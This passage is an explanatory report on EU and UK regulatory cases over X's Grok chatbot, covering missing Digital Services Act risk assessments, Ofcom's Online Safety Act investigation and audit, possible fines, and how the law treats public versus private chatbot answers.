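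The case was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of three annual risk reports. She argues that X had to include it, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that X's 2026 report discusses AI-made intimate images, but mostly as something people create elsewhere and bring to the platform.

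Britain has a similar but narrower duty. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a platform to reassess the risks from illegal content before it makes any significant change to its design or operation. Most chatbot mistakes, such as a wrong registration deadline, would not normally be illegal, so the duty does not cover them.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its own case on 12 January 2026. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is checking whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes. In February, Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok that uses accounts and devices under Ofcom's control, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The results could provide another measure of Grok's behaviour after the January restrictions.

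In October Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content and kept those about illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), if the evidence supports it, the next step is a provisional finding, to which X could respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

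The British rules also treat public and private answers differently. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the duties on illegal content cover chatbot answers that users share with each other or that come from searching the web, but not one-to-one exchanges that involve neither. A company could therefore reduce both its legal duties and the audience for its chatbot's mistakes by moving answers into private chats. However, private answers that draw on a web search, as Grok's often do, might still be covered.
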